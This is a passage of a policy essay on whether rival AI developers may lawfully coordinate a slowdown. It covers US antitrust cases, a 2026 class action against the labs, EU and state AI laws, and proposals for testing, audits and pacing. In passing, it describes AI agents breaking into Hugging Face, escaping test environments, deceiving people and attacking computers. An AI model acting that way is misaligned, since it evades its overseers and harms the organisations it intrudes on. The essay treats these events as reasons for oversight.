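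Eight past cases can't establish which features are necessary. They are also unrepresentative, because researchers and journalists write more about famous disasters and striking successes than about ordinary trade associations. Anyone who scores the cases already knows how they ended and may give the successes higher marks. The features also tend to occur together, so we can't tell from these cases how well INPO would have worked without the regulator behind it.

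### How frontier AI compares

Frontier AI scores 1 for shared reputation. A serious accident at one developer would probably bring rules for all of them. But investors still bought Anthropic's shares a few months after the break-ins of 2026, so they apparently did not expect the public to shut down the whole industry.

AI scores a 2 because it has few leading developers, which makes agreement easier. The score would fall if open-weight developers and smaller Chinese companies had to take part. It is the least reassuring of AI's scores, given what the cigarette companies and banks did.

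Outside groups have begun inspecting AI developers, but largely on the companies' terms. METR and Redwood Research examined models and safeguards directly, which is better than certifying a management system. But Anthropic could redact what METR published, and no developer has to let evaluators return after a bad report. Companies' scores for keeping their White House commitments also depended on what they chose to disclose.

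AI scores 0 for sanctions because no joint body can fine or expel a developer that breaks a safety promise. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause without penalty. A developer may be sued for lying to investors or negligently harming someone, but such lawsuits don't penalize it for abandoning a voluntary commitment.

The government backstop scores 1 because California, New York and the European Union have begun to require companies to publish safety frameworks. But no American agency licenses frontier models. If developers gave government testers access to unreleased models but could withdraw it, the testers would be in much the same position as the SEC with Bear Stearns. They might see the danger early and still hesitate to demand a delay.

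All the voluntary arrangements among AI developers are still in progress, so these scores could change quickly. INPO was more than five years old when it faced its hardest test at Peach Bottom, and Responsible Care had existed for a decade before anyone published a large study of its effects.

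## May competing AI companies lawfully agree to slow down?

The more binding an agreement between AI developers to slow down, the more it resembles a cartel. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and AI developers compete for the same customers, whereas many of the nuclear operators who founded INPO were not direct competitors.

### Acting alone and acting together

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A company acting alone can't break this rule, because an agreement needs at least two parties. Anthropic therefore faced no risk under Section 1 when it postponed its training run in November, provided it made the decision by itself. OpenAI could also have read the announcement, concluded that it could now wait too, and postponed a run of its own without violating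 Section 1. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court confirmed that rivals who merely watch and copy one another have not made an agreement. But if the two chief executives had told each other "we'll wait until January if you do", a court could find that they had made an agreement, even though they signed nothing.

A public offer to slow down lies in between. Before the incidents of the summer, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, as Felstead (2026) reports in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* An offer that nobody accepts does not violate Section 1. However, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also enforces a broader law against unfair competition, and has used it against companies that only invited a rival to collude. In 2006 it settled such a case with Valassis, a publisher of advertising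 inserts, which had used a public call with stock analysts to signal how it would end a price war. Anthropic's offer concerned safety and was part of a public policy debate, so the comparison is loose, but a cautious lawyer would still consider it.

### Two standards of review

Courts judge agreements between competitors by one of two main standards. They treat some agreements as illegal *per se*, which means automatically, without considering the companies' reasons. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. If five AI companies agreed to charge at least $30 a month, they could not defend themselves by showing that $30 was a fair price.

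Courts judge most other agreements case by case, under the rule of reason. The plaintiffs must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then show that it also helps competition, and the plaintiffs can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have helped just as much.

A joint slowdown looks a lot like a limit on output, since competitors would be agreeing to develop or release less than they otherwise would. The companies could answer that they would keep selling as many subscriptions as before, and that their products would just improve more slowly. This is a weak answer, because customers benefit from competition to make products better as well as cheaper.

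*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) identifies two better arguments for applying the rule of reason. Courts sometimes avoid automatic condemnation when they have little experience with a type of agreement, and they have never ruled on a pause in AI development. They may also avoid it when a product can't exist without cooperation. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court examined limits on televised college football under the rule of reason because teams can't hold a season without agreeing on rules. The Court still struck down the limits, and unlike the teams, AI companies already make their products without agreeing on a pace.

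### Why safety is a difficult defence

Even under the rule of reason, the companies might not be allowed to argue that their agreement makes the public safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended an ethical rule against competitive bidding, which barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen one of them. The association argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

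In the Court's view, the rule of reason is a test of whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. Courts applying it do not consider whether competition is good for the public, because Congress settled that question when it passed the Act. The Court added that an industry with special reasons to avoid competition should ask Congress for an exemption.

This is a problem for the collective framing. In the earlier five-company example, each delay saved outsiders 30 units and cost the delaying company 10. An economist would count the 30 units as the main reason for an agreement, but a court following the engineers' case would ignore them because fewer accidents for outsiders do not benefit competition.

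Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. The second reason is weak, since a badly designed bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. The scale of a possible AI disaster is a more important difference, but a judge who relied on it would be making the kind of exception that the Court left to Congress.

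The companies would have a stronger legal argument if they said that a common safety test would improve competition. Customers can't easily tell a safe model from a dangerous one, and a common test could help them compare products. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court was willing to consider a similar argument for limits on dentists' advertising. This argument supports sharing a test and publishing the results much better than it supports agreeing on a release date.

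Companies that lose an antitrust case also pay three times the damage they caused. Suppose 40 million subscribers could show that a joint slowdown made their subscriptions worth $2 a month less for six months. The damage would be $480m, and the companies would owe $1.44bn. The subscribers could collect all of it from one defendant, which could not make the others pay their share. A one in five chance of this result would add $288m to the expected cost of the slowdown. Felstead thinks the threat of such lawsuits deters companies from safety work that a court might eventually have approved.

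### Amodei's September essay

Anthropic's chief executive asked for help with this problem on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that he thought the Hugging Face incident would have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable and just as badly aligned. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

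Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when nobody knew how to use the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can deceive people and attack computers, which gives researchers something to study. He believed that another year or two of this research, before models reached critical abilities, could greatly reduce the risk.

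His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
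3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with ways to verify that everyone complies.

The second step, unlike the first, needs an agreement among competitors. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, Amodei suggested that it could cover the computing power used for training, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. These limits would restrict a rival's business much more than a shared safety test would.

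Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging". He proposed that the government mediate between the companies, or at least allow their discussions by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted by CBS News. He put more emphasis on legislation in his later proposals in November.

According to the lawsuit that followed, Amodei's rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all confirmed their agreement the same day. Altman differed from Amodei about the law, however. In a post that Tom's Hardware reproduces, he welcomed a federal framework but did not think OpenAI had to wait for an exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence". *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) dates this reply to two days after the essay. The next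 day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

The four subscribers filed their case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, in a federal court in California on 18 September. They accuse the companies of breaching Section 1 by agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly. They want treble damages for themselves and other subscribers, an order to stop the alleged agreement, and a jury trial.

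The complaint is based on executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs argue that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed their agreement in public, with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They say Amodei's request for a waiver shows that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's decision not to wait for one shows that they intended to go ahead anyway.

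A case that relies on public evidence can still succeed. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight as recipients and demanded minimum ticket prices for their films. The Supreme Court allowed the trial judge to infer an agreement because each distributor knew that the plan depended on the others and then took part in it. A public essay also lets each company know what its rivals have received.

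Showing what the AI companies agreed to do is harder. The distributors had adopted specific restrictions, while Amodei's essay proposed limits on progress in general terms. Someone could endorse the essay without accepting any particular limit on computing power or agreeing to delay any particular model. His first step, embedded evaluators, does not restrict output.

The argument about the waiver has a similar gap. Amodei thought that *certain* conversations needed one, and Altman thought OpenAI could begin *some* work without one. Both can be right if Altman meant work such as sharing information about dangerous behaviour in models. Treating the question of whether a plan is lawful as strong evidence of guilt would also discourage companies from asking it.

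The companies can explain much of their recent caution without an agreement. OpenAI slowed its Astra model in August, before the essay appeared, because of its own test results and rules. Anthropic kept releasing new models, including some in November. *Twombly* requires a complaint to allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and two companies that respond separately to similar accidents may behave alike.

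SpaceXAI has an additional defence. According to Tom's Hardware, the plaintiffs say the coordination began with the July open letter, but SpaceXAI was absent from that letter. Lehane also didn't include it among the companies OpenAI had been working with. The letter is weak evidence against the other defendants too, because it asked the government to act, and American law protects competitors who lobby the government together.

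Finally, the subscribers have to prove that they lost something, which would require estimating how much better ChatGPT or Claude would have been without the alleged agreement. That is difficult even for people who build these models. The subscribers don't have to prove that the safety concerns are false, because under the reasoning in the engineers' case, a real danger does not excuse an agreement to compete less. Stan notes that they do not allege that the concerns are false.

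SpaceXAI wanted to separate itself from the other defendants and invoked arbitration, according to Koenig (2026) in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*. Companies often prefer arbitration because it can force customers to bring claims one at a time, and few people would pursue a $12 claim alone. A judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* on 16 November. The decision was procedural and did not establish that an illegal agreement existed.

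If the case goes forward, the plaintiffs can demand internal records of the weeks of talks that Lehane described. Those records could matter more than anything the executives posted publicly. Notes about model evaluations would help the companies, but a shared timetable for new models would hurt them badly.

### Four ways to coordinate a pause

The legal risk depends on how companies arrange a pause. *Coordinated pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a scheme that begins with tests for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and pauses work on similar models. Other developers learn of the result and also pause work on similar models, while researchers investigate the danger and add safeguards. All the developers resume work once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

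Alaga and Schuett described four versions. The table gives the antitrust risk of each, following Felstead's analysis.

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low |
| Pausing agreement | Companies sign a contract to test, notify one another and pause | High, possibly illegal *per se* |
| Mutual auditor | Each company contracts separately with the same auditor | Uncertain, but more defensible than a direct agreement |
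| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the companies to pause | None for obeying it |

A voluntary pause is legally safe only if each company decides on it independently. In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building human-level AI first. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but would need the rival's consent to assist it. The two companies might then be agreeing to restrict output.

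Felstead also argues that pausing alone would accomplish little. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called on all labs to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. The pauses of 2026 suggest that Felstead is too pessimistic about delays of a few weeks, but he may well be right about a pause of a year.

The mutual auditor is meant to avoid a direct agreement between rivals. But each company promises to pause if *another* company's model fails, and this has a large effect on output. Suppose that five companies test similar models every quarter, and that each model independently has a 20 per cent chance of failing. If each company answered only for its own model, it would have to pause after 20 per cent of the tests. If a failure by any of them stopped all five, each would pause 67 per cent of the time:

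1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

A court could conclude that the companies had agreed to restrict one another's output and hired an auditor to administer the agreement. The companies could reduce this risk by dropping the promise to pause when a rival's model fails. Each company would then pay the auditor to test its own models and would pause only when one of them failed. But each would lose the assurance that its rivals were pausing too, which was the main reason to coordinate.

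According to Felstead, the real quagmire is that the commitments, notification, verification and penalties that make a pause effective also prove that competitors have an agreement. These features give each company in an assurance game the confidence to hold back, but they can also be used as evidence against the companies in court.

### Routes that already exist

Companies can already do some safety work together at lower legal risk, such as writing technical standards through an independent body. A 2004 American law guarantees that courts will judge such a body's standards work under the rule of reason, but it does not give the same protection to the companies that take part. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had claimed that plastic conduit was a fire hazard and recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against it. The Supreme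 Court refused to give the manufacturers antitrust immunity, even though the association's rules had allowed the recruits to vote.

The conduit case suggests that a requirement for every model to pass a test for hacking ability would be easier to defend if independent experts set the test and any developer, large or small, could take it. Felstead raises the possibility that a mutual auditor could itself be a standard-setting authority. The auditor would still have to explain why one company's failed test should stop another company's work.

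Companies can also share the cost of safety research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures. Partners that notify the government also limit their liability to actual damages, so the $1.44bn in the earlier example would fall to $480m. But the Act generally doesn't cover an agreement that restricts the partners' research outside the venture. Five developers could therefore use it to open a joint laboratory for studying deceptive models, but probably not to slow research in their own laboratories. Holland & Knight also considers the Act's protection only partial.

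A 2014 policy statement from the FTC and the Justice Department is a useful model for sharing warnings. The agencies explained that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to cause antitrust problems. On similar terms, OpenAI could presumably tell Anthropic how its agents had escaped from a test environment. However, as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes, the statement does not necessarily cover the pace of development or the timing of releases.

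A company that wants more certainty can describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. It can also ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. These answers reduce the risk of a lawsuit by the federal government, but subscribers and state governments can still sue, so a favourable letter would not have prevented the *Buist* case.

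A government-run process could give stronger protection, depending on its legal basis, but informal approval is not enough. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and gone along with their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. If the government only mediated, as Amodei suggests it might, the companies would therefore be exposed to antitrust liability unless a law authorised their agreement.

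The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they make voluntary agreements under government supervision. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. The president must first find that conditions may directly threaten national defence, and officials must approve the agreement and supervise the meetings. President Trump has called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", so he seems unlikely to make that finding for a slowdown, though a future president might.

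### The dispute over an exemption

Companies could avoid most of these difficulties if Congress exempted them from antitrust law. Some senators tried to add an AI exemption to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver, but *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) described AI companies as seeking a broad one that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

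The companies' argument for an antitrust waiver is strongest for agreements about pace, because the engineers' case makes a safety defence doubtful and only Congress can reliably protect the companies from private lawsuits. But not all of them made this argument. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Lehane saw no need for a waiver merely to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google.

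Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, objected on 15 September to companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. Stressing that this was his personal opinion, he said that regulation could protect established companies from new competitors, and that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" if they also wanted permission to coordinate. At an event in Washington, he said the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging", business slang for building barriers to competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, similarly complained about commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

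Ferguson was right to consider the two requests together. Suppose that a law required an audit costing $50m, and the largest developers also agreed to release new models less often. The audit would keep out small competitors that might have used the slowdown to catch up. This danger would be smaller if the law applied only to frontier models, as Amodei wants, and if the exemption did not let companies discuss prices or exclude newcomers. Ferguson's suspicion is a good reason to limit an exemption, but it does not show that every exemption would protect large developers from competition.

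Other officials doubted that companies needed one. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, told the labs that anyone with a concern "would get a meeting". Jonathan Kanter, who previously held the post, argued that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. He also said that AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to deliver safe products, which is close to treating restraint as individual prudence. That may be true of precautions a company can take alone, but it doesn't help a company that would delay for a year only if its rivals did too.

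Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", though they accept that safety talks can take place under a suitable structure. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers also worried that an exemption could strengthen the industry's largest companies.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts in November whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI abilities needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One recommended business review letters but wished for more confidence in today's agencies. Another preferred regulation that applied before harm occurred, arguing that the main developers had already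 shown that their incentives did not ensure safety.

One expert pointed out a weakness in relying on existing law. If officials approve a slowdown because its safety benefits outweigh the loss of competition, they may be making the comparison that the Supreme Court ruled out in the engineers' case. The expert still preferred guidance to an exemption, because agencies can withdraw guidance more easily when the technology changes. But guidance can't overrule the Supreme Court, so it is better suited to tests and warnings, which probably don't suppress competition much, than to a binding pause, which does.

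Felstead reaches a similar conclusion from the companies' side of the problem. He wants the agencies to explain when they would apply the rule of reason to a pause, and he thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at specified levels of capability. He opposes giving AI companies a general exemption.

### How carmakers cooperated on pollution

One of the Chamber's experts warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify agreements that restrict competition. In an American case about car pollution, the government accused companies of using cooperation on a public good to provide less of it.

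By the early 1950s, scientists had linked the smog over Los Angeles to car exhaust. Because clean air is a public good, few drivers would pay extra for equipment that mostly helped everyone else. The large American carmakers began a joint research programme, and in 1955 they agreed to share their pollution-control patents with one another free of charge. This seemed a sensible response to a collective action problem, because a useful invention by one company could quickly make every company's cars cleaner.

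In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls and to install new equipment only on dates that all of them accepted. Under such an agreement, a company that invented a better device could not use it to get ahead of the others, so it would have little reason to hurry. The companies settled in October 1969 without admitting they had broken the law, so no court tested the evidence at trial.

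Events in California support the government's account. The state had decided to require exhaust controls once it had approved at least two suitable devices. The carmakers said they could not have theirs ready before the 1967 models. In June 1964 the state approved four devices from independent manufacturers. Faced with having to buy their competitors' equipment, the carmakers found that they could fit their own controls to the 1966 models, a year earlier than they had said was possible.

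The alleged agreement set a ceiling, because no carmaker was supposed to do more than the others. An agreement can instead set a floor that every member must reach, while leaving each free to go higher. For example, AI companies could agree to test every new model for at least a month. But they should not agree to wait for one another before adopting a better safeguard, because each would then be promising not to act alone, even if it could.

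A floor can still restrict competition and might be illegal, but the distinction gives regulators a practical way to tell whether an agreement is likely to produce more safety. Regulators should also be wary if the companies jointly declare that a precaution is impossible. The 1969 settlement limited the carmakers' joint statements to regulators about pollution controls and required them to license their existing patents on those controls to anyone for free. An AI agreement could include similar terms, so that each developer tells the government separately what it can do and outsiders have access to useful safety methods.

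### Competition law in the European Union

An American exemption would not protect AI companies from European law if their agreement affected customers in Europe. Article 101 of the EU's governing treaty covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so rivals can break it by exchanging plans and adjusting their behaviour, even if they never promise each other anything.

European law is more flexible about justifications. In principle, companies can defend even a serious restriction by proving that it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and does not eliminate competition. In 2000 the European Commission approved an agreement among washing machine makers to stop producing their least efficient models, taking into account both the lower pollution and the savings on customers' electricity bills. AI companies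 could similarly argue that their subscribers are among the people a safer model would protect.

The Commission has also punished an agreement much like the one the Justice Department alleged in 1969. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875m for colluding with Daimler over equipment that cleans diesel exhaust. The three companies had the technology to reduce emissions further than the law required, but agreed not to compete by using it. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel.

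## What should the law require, and what can be left to companies?

The European carmakers agreed to do no more than the law required. How much an AI law should require, and what else a government should control, depends on why companies fall short without one.

### Four problems and their remedies

The least burdensome way to help customers judge safety is to require developers to disclose information. If developers have to publish test results and report accidents, customers, insurers and courts can treat careful developers better.

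Disclosure still relies on the company's own account. If a developer says that it monitors every AI agent it runs, nobody outside the company can check. An independent audit of the company's systems and records helps verify such claims.

Neither measure prevents free riding. A developer could truthfully report that it tests for a month less than its rivals and still win customers by releasing its model first. A common minimum, such as a month of testing for every frontier model, removes that advantage.

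Finally, neither liability nor an ordinary fine can adequately deter harm far larger than a company could pay for. To prevent such harm, a government needs the power to stop a release, or even a training run.

| Problem | Remedy | Acceptable to someone who relies on companies' self-interest? |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can't judge safety | Disclosure | Yes, because it makes caution more profitable |
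| Outsiders can't check promises | Audits | Yes, if the trust they earn is worth the cost |
| Free riding | Common minimum rules | Only where companies misjudge their own interests |
| Harm beyond what a company can pay for | Power to block | No, unless they accept that self-interest fails here |

Someone who thinks that companies have a duty to the public, as the nonprofits that sued in November do, can accept all four.

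The law can leave much to companies. For example, it could require a developer to detect an escaping agent within an hour but let the developer choose the monitoring software. The developer's engineers know their systems better than officials do and may soon invent improved tools. Companies can also be left to handle faults that mainly annoy paying customers, such as a chatbot that is bad at arithmetic, because those customers will notice and leave.

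### Laws in Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a common standard. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply, or order it to withdraw the model from the market.

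The Act's duties are broad, however, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. Companies that sign the code write their own safety frameworks and decide what level of risk is acceptable, so the common standard still depends partly on their judgement. The Act also applies much more clearly to models on the European market than to models a company keeps to itself, such as those that broke into Hugging Face.

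California's SB 53 mainly makes companies keep their own promises. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, but the law doesn't set a safety standard for the models. It does set some common disclosure rules. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger, and they may not punish employees who report serious dangers.

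New York's RAISE Act is similar, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates a state office to oversee them. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation, which requires developers to disclose their safety procedures, tests and incidents.

| Law | Which developers | Mainly enforces | Starts | Maximum penalty |
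|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (models with systemic risk) | Training above 10²⁵ calculations | A common standard, in general terms | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15m, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ and revenue above $500m | Companies' own frameworks | January 2026 | $1m per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Training above 10²⁶ and revenue above $500m | Companies' own frameworks | January 2027 | $1m, then $3m for later violations |

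A developer with $30bn in annual revenue could owe a penalty of $900m in Europe, but at most $1m for a single violation in California, or about 18 minutes of revenue. The California penalty may be enough to make a company file a report on time, but it won't make one keep a promise that costs billions.

A law that punishes broken promises also gives companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework for its legal obligations and a separate Preparedness Framework that goes beyond them. According to TensorFeed, a technology news site, the law can hold OpenAI only to the first. Anthropic also wrote a separate document for SB 53, and thezvi complains that it made one submission for the law and another "for real". In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. SB 53 would not necessarily have prevented this, because a developer can change its framework as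 long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

California's legislature has tried to deal with AI companies' promises that outsiders can't check. In 2026 it passed SB 813, which sets up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence and transparency. Independence matters because an audit by a firm that depends on the developer for its income may be little better than the garment factory inspections before the Rana Plaza collapse.

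### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's report of the signing, but nobody can enforce it in court.

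The Accord therefore addresses unverifiable promises with another promise. An external auditor could still help, especially if it publishes its findings. The legal risk of misleading investors may also keep a listed company honest about its controls. But a company can avoid that risk by describing weak controls accurately, and the Accord does nothing about a rival that never signed.

### Amodei's five principles

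Amodei wants a law that goes much further. In June 2026 he compared frontier models to aeroplanes, which must pass technical tests before carrying passengers. He proposed compulsory testing by qualified third parties for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

His November essay extended this into five principles for legislation. The fullest outline is in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile post on the conservative American blog Hot Air.

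1. *Risk assessment.* Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before release. They would disclose serious incidents publicly.
2. *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable, after following a defined procedure.
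3. *Embedded evaluators.* Inspectors from the government or a licensed organisation would work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, much as supervisors do in large banks.
4. *A speed limit.* Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to help build later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.
5. *Pacing.* An agency would set capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each. It would block models that crossed a threshold without the safeguards, even if they posed no imminent danger.

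The first two principles fill a gap in the existing laws, which focus on models that companies release. A check before release would have come too late to prevent the July attack on Hugging Face.

Anthropic says it has taken several steps towards these principles on its own. Besides its training delay and 14-day speed limit, it has begun working with embedded evaluators. It will also keep new frontier models from general release until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). These steps show that the measures are possible, but not that Anthropic could sustain longer versions without a law, and by its own argument it couldn't do so indefinitely.

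thezvi praised Anthropic and then OpenAI for promising evaluators employee-like access, but says neither has fully provided it, since even a company with nothing embarrassing to hide has trade secrets. A legal right of access would help, provided the law also made evaluators liable for leaking what they saw.

### How much would a speed limit slow things down?

Suppose a company takes 120 days to build each new generation of models, and can't start the next until the latest model is available to help build it. It completes about three generations a year. With Anthropic's 14-day wait, the cycle lasts 134 days and the company completes 2.7. With a 60-day wait, it completes two.

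A wait has a larger effect if AI has sped up the work. If a generation took 30 days, the company could complete 12 a year without a wait, but four with a 60-day wait. However fast the work became, a 60-day wait would allow no more than six generations a year, and a 90-day wait no more than four. Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow up to 26. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and the comparison fits because the wait matters most when the process is about to run away.

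These figures exaggerate the delay, because researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime. The rule also limits the number of steps but not their size. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who says nothing in the proposal would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". On the figures above, he's right about a company that can make large advances four times a year. A company might also avoid the wait by making a series of slightly better models, none "significantly" more capable than the last. To prevent this, the agency would have to compare each new model with the last one that went through the full waiting period.

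### OpenAI's call for national rules

OpenAI also says that voluntary commitments are no longer enough. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress on 9 September for compulsory national rules before it adjourned. He wants common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity, incident reporting and shared ways to measure progress towards self-improving AI. Developers would also have to monitor their models for behaviour that violates people's intentions.

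One of his proposals follows directly from the Hugging Face attack and would remedy a clear failure of disclosure. If a model under development breaks through another organisation's security and gains access to its protected systems or confidential information, the developer would have to notify that organisation promptly in writing.

OpenAI has been less willing than Anthropic to let the government decide whether a model may be released. In June it wanted compulsory federal evaluations but did not think regulators should make that decision, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026). Its position may have changed since. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists a compulsory alignment check before deployment among the company's September demands, but Lehane's essay describes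 that check as something OpenAI introduced for its own Astra model. Lehane does want governments to establish when development "should slow or stop", though this would have little effect unless someone had the power to order a slowdown or halt.

An evaluation that can't lead to a prohibition only serves as disclosure. It warns customers and embarrasses a careless company, which may well be enough for a moderately risky product. But if a model might cause a catastrophe, the public would learn of the danger and have to hope the company acted on it.

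The order in which a government introduces these measures matters too. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised the blueprint OpenAI published in June for listing obligations that need to be introduced in sequence, without stating their prerequisites. Third-party audits, for example, need auditors and standards to audit against. If Congress passed the whole list at once, it might get audits in name only.

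### Federal law and the states

Congress had not enacted a national framework when OpenAI made its appeal. The most restrictive bill before Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive regulations are in place.

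A different proposal came from the industry in October. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says this draft would have overridden (pre-empted) certain state AI laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic danger. He says it is the only federal bill that Anthropic's lobbyists have supported. Bullock liked Amodei's essay but predicts that the company will keep opposing strong legislation.

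The October draft is hard to reconcile with the November essay. Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants the government to act before a danger is imminent. Bullock understands Anthropic to be saying that the draft was a mistake, and he doesn't believe it. He suggests that a fair test would be to write the bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic publicly supports it.

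Federal pre-emption of state laws has a reasonable purpose, since fifty incompatible tests would be expensive and make nobody safer. OpenAI hopes that states will converge on similar rules that Congress can then adopt, which it calls "reverse federalism". But a weak federal law that displaces stronger state laws lowers the minimum for everyone. thezvi would let federal law override state law only on the specific matters that federal law already covers, which seems a sensible limit for frontier safety.

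The elections of November 2026 improved the prospects for a bill. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. If they all supported a bill, it would need the votes of four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

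Wiblin thinks some narrower measures could attract large majorities, such as protecting model weights from Chinese theft, and perhaps requiring incident reports and protecting whistleblowers. Someone who sees restraint as individual prudence can accept most of these, since they protect companies' property or help outsiders judge the companies. Common minimum rules and the power to block, which the collective framing particularly needs, are harder to get through Congress.

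### Binding promises in place of general rules

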